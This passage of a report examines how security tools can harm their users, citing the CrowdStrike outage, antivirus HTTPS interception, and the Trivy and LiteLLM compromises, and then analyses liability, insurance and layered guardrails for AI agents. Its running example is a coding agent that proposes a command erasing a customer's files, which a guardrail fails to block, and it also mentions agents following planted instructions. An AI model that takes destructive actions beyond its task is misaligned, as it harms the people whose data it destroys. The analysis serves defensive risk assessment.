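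Several checks missed the error. CrowdStrike's automated tests also accepted anything in the 21st position, and the program that validated rule files assumed that the sensor would supply all 21 items. Microsoft's certification tests covered each sensor version only with the rule files available at the time. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), customers could stay one or two sensor versions behind but could not delay rule files, so even those who delayed sensor updates received the faulty file at once.

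CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* reports that the outage disrupted airlines, banks, media and healthcare. The outage also led to lawsuits.

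Withdrawing the file did not repair computers that kept crashing before they could download the correction. Someone had to start each one in Windows' safe mode and delete the file. By 29 July, the number of sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the recovery was nearly complete after ten days.

CrowdStrike then corrected the miscount and made the sensor check that an item exists before reading it. It also began releasing rule files in stages. Each file now goes to a small group of computers first, and CrowdStrike looks for crashes, slow performance and sudden increases in false alarms before sending it to more. Customers can choose when and where to install the files. If CrowdStrike had sent the July file to 1% of the affected computers and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead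 of 8.5 million.

### Antivirus products that weakened encryption

Some security products have caused less visible damage by inspecting encrypted web traffic. A browser normally checks a website's certificate, a digital document that proves the site's identity, and then encrypts everything it sends. To scan this traffic, an antivirus program adds its own certificate to the computer's list of trusted certificates. It then connects to the website in the browser's place and gives the browser a substitute certificate. The browser can no longer check the real certificate, so the user's safety depends on how well the antivirus program checks it.

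In 2015, de Carné de Carnavalet and Mannan tested 14 antivirus and parental-control products that installed such certificates (*Killed by Proxy*, 2016). Twelve of the products intercepted traffic, and all 14 weakened the computer's security in some way. With default settings, four let an attacker on the network impersonate any website, and two more did so once the user turned on filtering. One antivirus product accepted every certificate after its licence expired, and the expired licence also blocked the update that would have fixed the problem. One parental-control product left its certificate behind when the user uninstalled it.

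*The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues) examined 7.75 billion connections to three internet services in 2015 and 2016. It estimated that software or equipment other than the browser had intercepted 5% to 10% of the connections, and compared the security of each intercepted connection with what the user's browser would have provided.

| Intercepted connections to | More secure | Less secure | Severely broken |
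|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox's update servers | 0.0% | 65.7% | 36.8% |
| Online shops | 4.1% | 26.5% | 17.7% |
| Online shops, through office network equipment | 0.9% | 62.3% | 58.1% |
| Sites that use the web company Cloudflare | 14.0% | 45.3% | 16.0% |

Nearly all the severely broken connections also count as less secure. Interception improved some connections because the user's browser was out of date. Security products did not cause all of the damage. Nearly half of the intercepted Firefox connections involved Android software that the researchers could not identify.

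Durumeric and colleagues also tested 20 products that run on users' computers, and 18 weakened connections, 10 of them severely. The other two copied the browser's encryption choices, so scanning does not have to weaken the encryption itself. Both studies measured weaknesses rather than attacks, and neither measured how much malware the scanning caught.

Some vendors fixed their products after these studies, and later tests were more encouraging. Berbecaru, Sisinni and Simone (2024), in *On the Evaluation of X.509 Certificate Processing in Transport Layer Security Interceptors*, ran 49 tests in 2022 on two antivirus products, from Kaspersky and ESET, and two general-purpose proxies. All four rejected certificates with forged signatures or unknown issuers, or warned the user about them. But only ESET's product rejected a certificate that its issuer had cancelled, and it failed to when the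 website ran on Nginx, a common web server.

The old problem has also recurred. Bitdefender (2024) disclosed in October 2024 that its web scanning did not properly check certain certificates, which could let an attacker intercept a connection. Security Affairs' *ESET fixed a high-severity bug in the Secure Traffic Scanning Feature* describes a similar flaw in ESET's products.

An outside tool that inspects an agent's encrypted network traffic would have to intercept it in much the same way. A tool that uses a hook can avoid this because the harness passes it the tool call before any encryption.

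### A flaw in Docker's MCP Gateway

Docker's MCP Gateway connects agents to MCP servers and runs those servers in containers, which isolate them from the rest of the computer. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55887* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how a malicious container package could break that isolation. If a user chose the package, or the user's catalogue included it, its maker could access the computer's files and run programs with full administrator rights.

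A researcher reported the flaw to Docker on 20 May 2026, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Docker MCP Plugin OCI Image Label Parsing Argument Injection Remote Code Execution* (2026), and Docker released a fix. Agent Security Index lists versions 0.21.0 to 0.42.1 as affected and 0.42.2 as fixed. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50746* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 8.7 out of 10.

The gateway had an earlier serious flaw, which GitLab lists with a score of 9.6 and Docker fixed in version 0.28.0. A user who installed that version for this fix would still have had the later flaw.

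The gateway could make a user less safe than having no gateway. A malicious MCP server that runs directly on a laptop usually has only the user's rights, but one behind the gateway could exploit this flaw to gain administrator rights. The gateway's isolation may still have contained other malicious or faulty servers that did not exploit the flaw.

### Malicious versions of a security scanner

Attackers can also turn a security tool against its users by taking over its updates. Trivy is an open-source scanner that many companies run automatically when they build software. GCVE's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* (2026) records that on 19 March 2026 an attacker used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version. The attacker also targeted a component that runs Trivy in automated builds, replacing 76 of its 77 labelled versions with software that stole passwords and access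 keys. As a result, even companies that had chosen to stay on an older version could receive the malicious software.

Trivy's maintainers had already dealt with an intrusion by the same attacker, which became known on 1 March. They replaced their credentials afterwards, but not all at once, and the attacker kept some access.

The malicious version of Trivy still scanned users' software and produced normal results, according to a CrowdStrike analysis cited by Trend Micro, so users had little reason to suspect anything. The attacker then used credentials stolen through Trivy to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a gateway between applications and language models, on 24 March. In *When Your Scanner Becomes the Weapon*, the security vendor Legit Security estimates that LiteLLM is present in about 36% of cloud environments and notes that it can access the keys for every AI service it connects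 to.

Most of the known harm came from the scanner, Trivy. Codekeeper's *Trivy Compromise, Not LiteLLM, Drove Most of the March Supply Chain Exposure* reports that the security company SOCRadar identified 2,188 affected organisations, and that 95% of them had lost data before the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared. Codekeeper says those versions were available for 40 minutes, while Legit Security says they were available for about five and a half hours.

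### When many users share a supplier

The CrowdStrike outage affected less than 1% of Windows computers but caused widespread disruption because, as Microsoft explained, many organisations that run critical services used the same product. Failures that happen at the same time are worse than the same number of failures at different times.

Suppose ten hospitals in a city each use a security product that has a 1% chance per year of disabling its customers' computers for a day. If all ten use the same product, there is a 1% chance per year that they all lose their computers at once and cannot take each other's patients. If each uses a different product, there is nearly a 10% chance per year that at least one hospital has an outage, but it will almost certainly be the only one that day. The average number of outages per hospital is the same in both cases.

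Using different brands of safety tool does not guarantee this independence. Two tools may send their doubtful cases to the same language model, as NeMo Guardrails and AgentTrust did in Yang's tests. If that model became unavailable, tools that fail closed would stop many companies' agents at once, and tools that fail open would leave them all unchecked. The tools might also make the same mistakes, so an attack that got past one would be more likely to get past the other.

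Variety also has drawbacks, since a company with two suppliers has two products to maintain, and a large supplier can usually do more testing than a small one. A single company can take the simpler precaution of keeping some computers or agents on a different product, so that essential work can continue if the main product fails.

### Blocked work, conflicts and false confidence

Less dramatic failures are likely to be more common. A false alarm can cause damage if it stops an agent partway through a job. For example, an agent moving customer records between databases may have already deleted some from the old one when a tool blocks it from writing to the new one. The user then has to work out which records are missing. A new rule in the tool could cause this for thousands of users on the same day, which is why CrowdStrike now looks for sudden increases in false alarms as well as crashes.

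Adding one protection can also disable part of another. Browsers run certain checks on website certificates, such as consulting a list of cancelled ones. When an antivirus program intercepts the connection, the browser cannot run these checks on the real certificate, and Durumeric and colleagues found that the products they tested did not run them either.

Something similar could happen with agent tools. If one tool shortened or rewrote a command before another checked it, the second would check a different command from the one the agent proposed. An antivirus program might also mistake an agent tool's list of dangerous commands for malware and delete it. A company that installs two tools should test them together, even if each has worked well alone.

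A faulty tool can also make people feel safer than they are. Some of the products de Carné de Carnavalet and Mannan tested made weakly encrypted connections look stronger to the browser, so it didn't warn the user. Trivy's normal results also gave users false reassurance. People who believe a tool is protecting them may give an agent access they would otherwise refuse.

### Comparing the damage with the protection

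None of these incidents shows that users would have been better off without security tools. CrowdStrike's product stopped all 50 attacks in AV-Comparatives' 2025 test, and the return of about 99% of its sensors within ten days suggests that few customers removed it immediately after the outage. (Some may have been tied to contracts or had no replacement ready.)

Whether a safety tool is worth the risk depends on how much harm it prevents. Suppose a company's agents have a 5% chance each year of causing a $200,000 loss, an average of $10,000 a year. RAIL Guard's check on tool calls reduced unsafe actions by about 27%, and a similar reduction in losses would save the company $2,700 a year. If an attack through the safety tool would also cost $200,000, the chance of such an attack must be below 1.35% a year for the tool to do more good than harm. For a safety tool that prevented 90% of the losses,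 the limit would be 4.5%.

These calculations leave out the tool's price, its false alarms and any harm to people outside the company, but they still show why broad access is harder to justify for a tool that catches only a minority of harmful actions. The incidents alone are not enough to estimate how likely an attack through a tool is, because they exclude tools that ran without trouble.

### Reducing the risk

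The most general precaution is to give a tool no more access than it needs. A gateway that only has to read a customer database should not hold a password that can delete it, and a scanner should not run where it can reach the keys for publishing software. An attacker who took over either tool would then gain much less. However, a tool with less access may also check fewer actions, as the comparison of kernel tools with gateways showed. Microsoft is trying to reduce that trade-off on Windows with a new platform for security products outside the kernel.

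Digital signatures let a computer confirm that an update came from the supplier and that nobody has altered it since. They protect against an attacker who can tamper with a download but cannot sign it. They would not have prevented the CrowdStrike outage, because the faulty file came from CrowdStrike itself.

Staged updates work better against that kind of mistake, since the first computers to crash serve as a warning. They are less useful against malicious updates like Trivy's, which appear to work normally. Staging also delays protection. If a new attack spreads within hours and a supplier takes two days to send out the rule against it, most customers won't have the rule in time. A supplier could shorten the stages for urgent rules, but CrowdStrike's experience suggests it should not skip them.

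Companies can also wait before installing new versions. Waiting one day would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM versions, which were removed within hours, but not the altered Trivy versions, which had old labels. To block those, a company needs to record a digital fingerprint of the version it has tested and refuse anything that doesn't match. Neither precaution should delay a fix for a known flaw, such as Docker's, for longer than it takes to test the fix.

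If a tool processes data on the user's own computer, a break-in at the supplier does not expose every customer's commands and files. Durumeric and colleagues made a related recommendation to antivirus companies, which was to inspect web content in the files and browser memory their products could already access instead of intercepting the encrypted connection. But local processing doesn't help if the program itself is malicious. Trivy, for example, ran inside its users' own systems and sent their credentials out.

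Users also need to be able to switch a tool off when it is broken. CrowdStrike's customers could do this, but someone had to work on each computer individually. A company should practise the procedure on a few machines before it depends on the tool, and check that uninstalling the tool also removes its certificates, passwords and hooks. It should also find out whether the agent stops or carries on without the tool, since this varies between agents. The agent should not be able to use the off switch, because it could do so by mistake or by following a planted instruction.

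## Who is liable when a guarded agent causes harm

Suppose a small firm stores files for its customers. An employee asks a coding agent to delete old test data, and the agent proposes a command that would also erase one customer's files. The firm has installed a third-party tool to check the agent's commands, but the tool wrongly allows this one. There is no backup, and the customer loses $50,000.

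Four businesses contributed to the loss. The model developer trained the model that wrote the command, the agent maker built the harness that ran it, and the tool maker supplied the check that failed. The storage firm, as the employer, chose and used these products. The closest court cases concern burglar alarms, antivirus software and the CrowdStrike outage, so any account of how courts would divide this loss is partly guesswork.

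### Who can sue whom

| Defendant | Claim by the storage firm | Claim by the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Contract, but only if the firm bought the model directly | Negligence or product liability |
| Agent maker | Contract, within its limits | Negligence or product liability |
| Tool maker | Contract, within its limits | Negligence or product liability |
| Storage firm | | Contract, negligence or data protection law |

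The customer's simplest claim is against the storage firm, because the two have a contract. Courts generally hold employers responsible for what employees do in their work, and the firm cannot easily avoid liability by blaming software it chose. After paying the customer, the firm can try to recover the money from its suppliers.

The suppliers' contracts may leave the firm with very little. Software contracts often exclude indirect losses, such as missed profits, and cap liability for other losses at roughly a year's fees. If the tool costs $40 a year and its contract has such a cap, the firm can recover at most $40 of the $50,000 from the tool's maker. Common open-source licences provide a program "as is" and exclude liability as far as the law allows.

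### What happened when burglar alarms failed

Alarm companies have long used similar terms. In March 2004, burglars spent several hours cutting into a bank vault in Manhattan with blowtorches, and nobody called the police. They took about $590,000 of the bank's cash and $927,000 of property from customers' safe deposit boxes. The bank's contracts with two alarm companies, ADT and Diebold, each limited the alarm company's liability to $250.

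In New York, a company can limit its liability for ordinary carelessness but not for gross negligence, which means reckless indifference to other people's rights (*Abacus Fed. Sav. Bank v ADT Sec. Servs., Inc*, 2012). The bank in that case alleged that ADT and Diebold had known for weeks or months that their equipment was malfunctioning and had warned nobody at the branch. New York's highest court held that this would be gross negligence if true, so the claim against ADT could proceed despite the limit on its liability. The claim against Diebold failed because the bank had agreed to seek recovery for such losses only from its insurer. The court did not let the bank claim for its customers' stolen property.

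A missing rule in an agent safety tool would probably count as ordinary carelessness. In a similar case, New York courts enforced an alarm company's exclusion clause after the company failed to work out that burglars, not birds, had set off its alarm. A tool maker would be at greater risk of liability if it had known for months that its check did not work with a popular agent and had kept quiet.

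### Delta v. CrowdStrike

Delta Air Lines is testing such limits on a much larger scale. It cancelled about 7,000 flights after the CrowdStrike outage and sued the company in October 2024, claiming more than $500 million in losses. The companies' 2022 contract caps CrowdStrike's liability and excludes indirect losses, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* (2025).

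On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe of a Georgia state court ruled that Delta could try to prove gross negligence by CrowdStrike, as Reuters reported in *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Delta alleges that CrowdStrike released the update without minimal testing or trying it on a few computers first. Ellerbe also allowed a computer trespass claim, based on Delta's allegation that it had opted out of automatic updates. Customers could not delay CrowdStrike's rule files, so this claim may depend on whether Delta's opt-out covered them.

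Ellerbe dismissed Delta's fraud claims about statements made before the 2022 contract, and Delta withdrew its product liability claim. She also rejected Delta's general arguments against the economic loss rule, which usually stops a company from using a negligence claim to recover financial losses that its contract already covers. She reasoned that two sophisticated companies could have agreed on different terms.

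Georgia courts dismiss a claim at this stage only if they are certain it cannot succeed, so the ruling did not establish that CrowdStrike was at fault. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to cap any payment below $10 million. If Delta proves gross negligence and the court then refuses to enforce the cap, as a New York court would, the payment could be many times larger. In its securities filing for the quarter to 30 April, CrowdStrike (2026) reported no later ruling and said the parties were still exchanging evidence.

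The outage has been expensive for CrowdStrike even without a judgment in Delta's favour. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* lists related expenses, after expected insurance payments, of $60 million in the financial year to January 2025 and $118 million in the following year. A large vendor therefore has reason to avoid such failures even if courts uphold its contracts. A start-up with few assets has less to lose, and might go bankrupt before paying a large judgment.

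### Claims by people who signed no contract

The storage firm's customer never agreed to the tool maker's terms, so a liability cap in those terms should not bind the customer. But without a contract, the customer must normally show that the tool maker owed them a duty of care. Courts limit such duties to avoid exposing a company to claims from everyone its mistake might affect.

Airline passengers made this kind of claim against CrowdStrike, seeking compensation for costs such as new flights, hotel rooms and missed work. A federal court dismissed the case in June 2025 because a law that deregulated the airlines overrides such claims, just as it would if the passengers had sued the airlines directly (Bloomberg Tax, *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage*, 2025). The appeals court upheld the dismissal on 20 May 2026 without giving reasons (Fifth Circuit, 2026). The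 passengers then asked all of the court's judges to reconsider (Chiem, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*, 2026).

The trial court's reasoning depends on airline law, so it would not apply to a storage firm's customer. Even in the airline cases, the business that used the failed product may still be liable. In January 2026, a federal judge let Delta's passengers pursue some claims against Delta itself, as Caulder reported in *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (2026).

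A case against the web security company Cloudflare is more encouraging for outsiders. The cryptocurrency lender Celsius kept assets on BadgerDAO, a platform that used Cloudflare's services. Celsius says a flaw in Cloudflare's system let a hacker obtain an access key for the platform, which cost Celsius more than $50 million. Cloudflare argued that it had no contract or other relationship with Celsius, and that BadgerDAO had neglected basic security and relied on a free service.

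In May 2025, Glenn let *Meghji v. Spadafora* continue. He wrote that under New York law, a security company may owe a duty to a limited group of people if it is in a unique position to protect them from foreseeable harm. Its carelessness need only be a substantial factor in the loss, so the foreseeable acts of a hacker or a careless customer do not automatically excuse it. Glenn had to assume that Celsius's allegations were true, so the decision did not establish that Cloudflare had done anything wrong.

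The storage firm's customer could argue that the tool maker knew its product would protect other people's records. But Cloudflare had allegedly ignored repeated warnings about a flaw, whereas the tool maker may have missed a single unusual command. The group the tool protects is also hard to limit if thousands of firms use it, each with thousands of customers.

The customer could make a similar claim against the agent maker for failing to require approval before a mass deletion, or against the model developer for training a model that deleted things too readily. Either company would probably reply that it reasonably expected the firm to use the agent with care. The economic loss rule may also block the claim, since many American courts reject negligence claims for purely financial losses even when the parties have no contract with each other. The result could depend on whether the court treats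 erased data as damaged property.

### Would Section 230 protect the tool maker?

In the United States, Section 230(c)(2)(B) of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields makers of filtering software from liability for giving people the technical means to restrict access to certain material. This includes obscene, violent and harassing material, and anything the provider or user considers "otherwise objectionable".

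Congress was responding to a 1995 New York ruling that an online service which filtered some content became responsible for offensive content it missed. Members worried that such rulings discouraged companies from making filters for parents.

In *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc* (Rymer and Fisher, 2009), an advertising software maker sued the antivirus company Kaspersky for blocking its program. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 230 protected Kaspersky. Judge Fisher agreed with the result but warned that unlimited protection could cover blocking that Congress never meant to protect. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Restricts Immunity for Filtering Objectionable Content*, for more than ten years no court held a maker of blocking software liable on those grounds.

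The same appeals court set a limit in *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (Schroeder and Rawlinson, 2019). Two security companies had competed for eight years without flagging each other's products. In late 2016 Malwarebytes changed its criteria and began labeling two of Enigma's programs as potentially unwanted. Judge Schroeder, writing for the majority, held that Section 230 does not protect a company that blocks a rival's software to suppress competition. Judge Rawlinson dissented, arguing that the law's wording contains no such exception.

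Although Malwarebytes had lost that protection, the trial court dismissed the case again in 2021, this time on its merits, as Goldman (2021) reports in *As Expected, Malwarebytes Defeats Enigma’s Lawsuit Without Section 230’s Help*. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit revived most of Enigma's claims, holding that labels such as "malicious" and "threat" could be factual statements that a court can test.

An agent guardrail most closely resembles antivirus software when it blocks someone else's product. If a tool stops an agent from connecting to an MCP server and the server's owner sues, the tool maker could rely on *Zango*. Its defense would be weaker if it sold a competing server. A company that makes both agents and guardrails could face the same problem if its guardrail blocked a rival's agent.

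The storage firm's customer complains of the opposite, that the tool failed to block something. Section 230 would probably not protect the tool maker here, although neither *Zango* nor *Enigma* settles the point. Wrongly allowing a command does not restrict access to anything, and a command written by the firm's own agent is not really the kind of online material Congress had in mind. The tool maker could argue that Congress wanted to encourage imperfect filters, and that a company that tries to stop harm should not be worse off than one that does nothing.

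A tool that runs entirely on the user's computer may not qualify for protection under Section 230, which covers providers and users of an "interactive computer service". Kaspersky qualified partly because its software connected to the company's update servers.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

A private customer in the EU will often have a stronger claim. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) provides compensation for damage from a defective product even if the manufacturer took all reasonable care. A contract cannot limit an injured person's right to this compensation, so caps and disclaimers like those in *Abacus* and Delta's contract would have no effect on such a claim.

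The Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that enter the market or first come into use after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, but the EU has since corrected it. Products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 directive, although an update that substantially changes an agent could bring the agent under the new one.

Member states have until 9 December to put the Directive into national law. With less than four months left, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. People generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so claimants in a country that misses the deadline have to rely on its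 existing law, which courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can.

Software is a product under the Directive, whether it runs on a laptop or in the cloud, so the agent and the safety tool are both products. The company that develops software is its manufacturer. The model is a component of the agent if the agent maker builds it in. If a defect in the model makes the agent defective, the customer can claim the full loss from either the agent maker or the model developer, and whichever one pays can try to recover a share from the other.

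An agent maker is also liable for another company's component if it authorised or consented to the connection. According to the Directive's introduction, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid them. So an agent maker should not become liable for every tool that uses its hooks, and fear of liability under this law is a weak reason to refuse access. But it would share responsibility for a tool's defects if it presented that tool as part of its product.

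The storage firm doesn't become a manufacturer just by using these products. The customer can still sue it under national law for breach of contract or negligence.

The Directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity, such as a volunteer's hobby project. If an agent maker builds that project into a commercial product, the agent maker, not the volunteer, is liable for its defects. The Directive does cover software that a company gives away as part of its business, or supplies in exchange for personal data that it uses for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. HOL Guard is harder to classify because a consortium publishes it as open source and also sells a team version.

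### Proving that a guardrail was defective

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect. For a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, courts must consider any failure to prevent it. A guardrail is such a product, but a single miss would not automatically prove a defect, because courts must consider all the circumstances.

Advertising would be one of the circumstances that help determine whether a safety tool is defective. People can expect more from a tool whose maker promises to stop all dangerous commands than from one described as an extra layer of protection. But a warning in the small print cannot make a defective product safe. The existence of a better tool doesn't by itself prove a defect.

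The agent maker cannot simply blame an inattentive user. Manufacturers must allow for foreseeable misuse, and the Directive's introduction gives the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. Users commonly approve permission prompts by reflex, which seems just as foreseeable. The introduction also states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm the behaviour causes.

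Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product reached the market. They lose this defence if the software is still under their control and the defect comes from an update they supplied or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A commercial tool maker that stopped updating its rules could therefore be liable when those rules no longer catch common attacks. The Directive does not require companies to keep issuing updates, and a manufacturer is not responsible if the owner fails to install one.

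Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It would be hard to use for prompt injection in general, which is well known, but it might cover an entirely new type of failure. Countries can restrict this defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

The customer has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which would be difficult without access to the companies' records. Once the customer has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, which here might include the tool's rules, its test results and a record of why it allowed the command. If the tool maker refuses, the court must presume that the tool was defective, although the tool maker can try to rebut this.

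A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the customer shows that the defect or link is likely. The customer does not have to explain how the AI system works. These rules cannot recover evidence that was never recorded, such as a command that a tool left out of its log to protect the user's privacy.

### Which losses count

The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to property, except property used only for work. It also covers the destruction of data that is not used for professional purposes. These limits exclude much of the harm that office agents are likely to cause.

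| What happens | Covered by the Directive? |
|---|---|
| The agent erases a private customer's family photographs | Probably yes |
| It erases the same photographs, but the customer has a free backup | Usually no, because there is no financial loss |
| It erases a shop's accounts | No, because the shop uses them professionally |
| It erases a clinic's record of an allergy, and a patient is injured as a result | Yes for the injury, no for the record |
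| It leaks the photographs without erasing them | No, but data protection law may provide compensation |

The Directive probably covers the photographs because the customer uses them privately, even though the firm stores them as part of its business. If a company suffers the $50,000 loss, it cannot recover anything under the Directive and must rely on contracts and national law, much as it would in the United States.

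### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets rules for how companies reduce risks in advance and mostly leaves compensation to other laws. Its most detailed duties apply to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so they would not normally apply to an agent that tidies a storage firm's files.

For a high-risk system, the provider must manage risks, build in logging and human oversight, and make the system accurate and secure. The business that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. A company that supplies a component must agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from that requirement, unless the component is a general-purpose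 AI model. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, including giving information to companies that build on their models.

The rules on evidence connect the two laws. If a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, a court must presume that the product was defective. If a log that the AI Act required is missing, that could therefore help the customer win. The Act's duties start on different dates, and the EU has been revising some of those dates, so the customer would have to check which duties applied on the day of the deletion.

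### Should a user pay for turning down a tool?

Suppose the storage firm had known of a suitable tool and decided not to install it. The agent maker might argue that the firm should bear part of the loss. CrowdStrike and Microsoft have made a similar argument about Delta, blaming its slow recovery on its old computer systems and its refusal of their help (CRN, *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*).

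Most American states reduce a claimant's compensation in proportion to the claimant's share of the fault. If the firm lost $50,000 worth of its own data and a jury found it 20% at fault, it would receive $40,000. Many states award nothing once the claimant's share reaches about half, and a few award nothing if the claimant was at fault at all.

There is a reasonable case for reducing the firm's compensation. The firm knew which records were valuable and how much freedom it had given the agent. If careless users could recover all their losses, careful users would help pay for them through higher prices, and people would have less reason to install safety tools.

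A user may have good reasons for not running a safety tool. Buyers often cannot tell a good tool from a bad one, and even a good one takes time and may read private data. Some users of hosted agents cannot install one at all. American law already limits blame for skipping some precautions. Many states, for example, restrict or forbid the argument that an injured driver should have worn a seat belt.

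The agent maker would also have to show that the missing tool would probably have prevented the deletion. RAIL Guard's check on tool calls reduced unsafe actions by only about 27%, so with a tool like that, the deletion would more likely than not have happened anyway. Other tools have much higher test scores, so it would be better to run the actual command through the tool in question and see whether the tool blocks it.

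A user who turns off a protection built into the agent has a weaker excuse than one who declines to buy another company's safety product, because the built-in protection costs nothing extra and the agent's maker has tested it with the agent. The introduction to the EU Directive makes a similar distinction. It gives failure to install a manufacturer's update as an example of negligence that can reduce compensation, but does not mention failure to buy a separate safety product.

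None of this should reduce the customer's compensation, since the customer had no say in the firm's decision. Under the Directive, a third party's mistake does not reduce what a manufacturer owes the injured person. If a private customer lost photographs worth $10,000 because the agent was defective and the storage firm was careless, the agent maker would owe the full $10,000 and could then try to recover part of it from the firm under national law. In an American state where each defendant pays only its own share, the same customer might receive only $7,000 if the firm was 30% at fault and bankrupt.

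### Who could have prevented the loss most cheaply?

Economists and some judges approach liability by asking who could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost. If that party has to pay for the harm, it has a reason to prevent it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this approach, called the cheapest-cost-avoider test, in the 1960s and 1970s.

Suppose a developer can add a confirmation step before mass deletions for $2 per user, and an outside tool costs each user $40. Either would prevent $25 of expected loss per user.

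| Precaution | Cost per user | Loss prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's fix | $2 | $25 | $23 |
| Outside tool | $40 | $25 | −$15 |

Only the developer's fix is worth its cost. With a million users, the developer would spend $2 million to prevent $25 million of harm. If the law made users bear the loss instead, they would have no reason to buy a $40 tool that saves them $25, and the harm would continue. They would pay $2 more for an agent with the fix, but only if they could tell which agents had it.

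By the same figures, a user who declined this tool was probably not careless. American judges sometimes define carelessness as failing to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent, and this tool costs $40 but is likely to prevent only $25 of harm.

Shared fault doesn't always remove the developer's incentive to prevent harm. If courts made users bear half of a $25 loss per user, the developer would still pay for a $2 fix to avoid its $12.50 share. It would keep that fix as long as its share of the loss was above 8%. But it would drop a $15 fix, even though the fix would still prevent $25 of harm. Letting developers point to safety tools that users declined is therefore most damaging when a safeguard is worth having but expensive.

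The cheapest avoider can also be the user, the storage firm or the tool's maker. A user whose agent does ten times as much risky work might face $250 of preventable loss, so the $40 tool would be worth buying if the developer had not added the fix. Only the storage firm knows which database holds live records, and it might restrict the agent's access to that database in a few minutes. Once a tool is in use, its maker is probably best placed to add a missing rule that would protect every customer.

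Courts rarely have such exact figures. A developer's confirmation step might irritate millions of users, and few would report it. The test is still useful because it compares the precautions each party could have taken, instead of holding the last person who could have stopped the command responsible.

### What insurers cover and require

Insurance may cover the storage firm's loss before any court decides who is liable. But some insurers are wary of AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. A policy with the broadest exclusion may not cover harm that a firm's agent causes. A separate cyber policy might still cover it, so the firm needs to check both.

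Even specialist cover leads to disputes. United Airlines' cyber insurer told a federal court that it owes the airline nothing for the CrowdStrike outage because other parties have already fully compensated the airline (Law360, *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*). Insurance can also protect the vendor. CrowdStrike expects its policies to pay for the settlements it has offered some customers. It also gives some customers a limited warranty against security breaches, and its insurer shares the cost.

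An insurer that pays a claim can usually try to recover the money from whoever caused the loss. Diebold avoided this in the bank burglary case because its contract made the bank give up such claims. If the storage firm signs a similar clause with its tool maker, the insurer may have to bear the whole loss and could charge more for the policy. Reed Smith advises companies to review their insurance, including cover for lost or corrupted data, before the new Directive takes effect.

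Cyber insurers often ask applicants whether they use endpoint security, and may charge more or refuse cover if they don't. They may also try to cancel a policy if an applicant's answers were wrong. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a manufacturer's policy after a ransomware attack, alleging that the company had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, an extra login check. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

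Insurers could make similar demands about agents. AIUC, a start-up launched in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard. Such requirements could lead firms to adopt safety tools they would never have looked for themselves, and insurers would have a financial reason to choose tools that work.

An insurer would need to ask which agents a firm's safety tool covers, which actions it blocks and what happens when it fails. Asking only whether the firm has a tool would reveal little, because the firm could answer yes while running it in record-only mode, or while its agents mostly acted through paths the tool could not check. The insurer should also ask about backups, since a recent copy of the customer's records would have prevented most of the $50,000 loss whichever company was at fault.

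## Whether outside tools can replace developer safeguards

The developer's safeguards and the outside tool could each have stopped the storage firm's agent from erasing the customer's files, but both let the command through. The benefit of having both depends on how often the tool catches what the developer's safeguards miss and on how many people have it.

### A model with two layers

A simple model combines these quantities. All its inputs are illustrative and don't describe any real product. Let *m* be the developer safeguards' miss rate, *t* the share of the remaining harmful actions that the tool also misses, and *a* the share of users who have the tool. If every user's agent attempts equally many harmful actions, then:

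average miss rate = m × (1 − a × (1 − t))

If developer safeguards miss 10% of harmful actions and an outside tool misses 20% of those, 2% of harmful actions get through for people who use the tool and 10% for everyone else. With 30% adoption, the average is 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.6%, so the tool reduces harm to its users by four-fifths but total harm by only about a quarter. If the tool stops only half of what the developer safeguards miss, the rate is 5% for its users and 8.5% on average.

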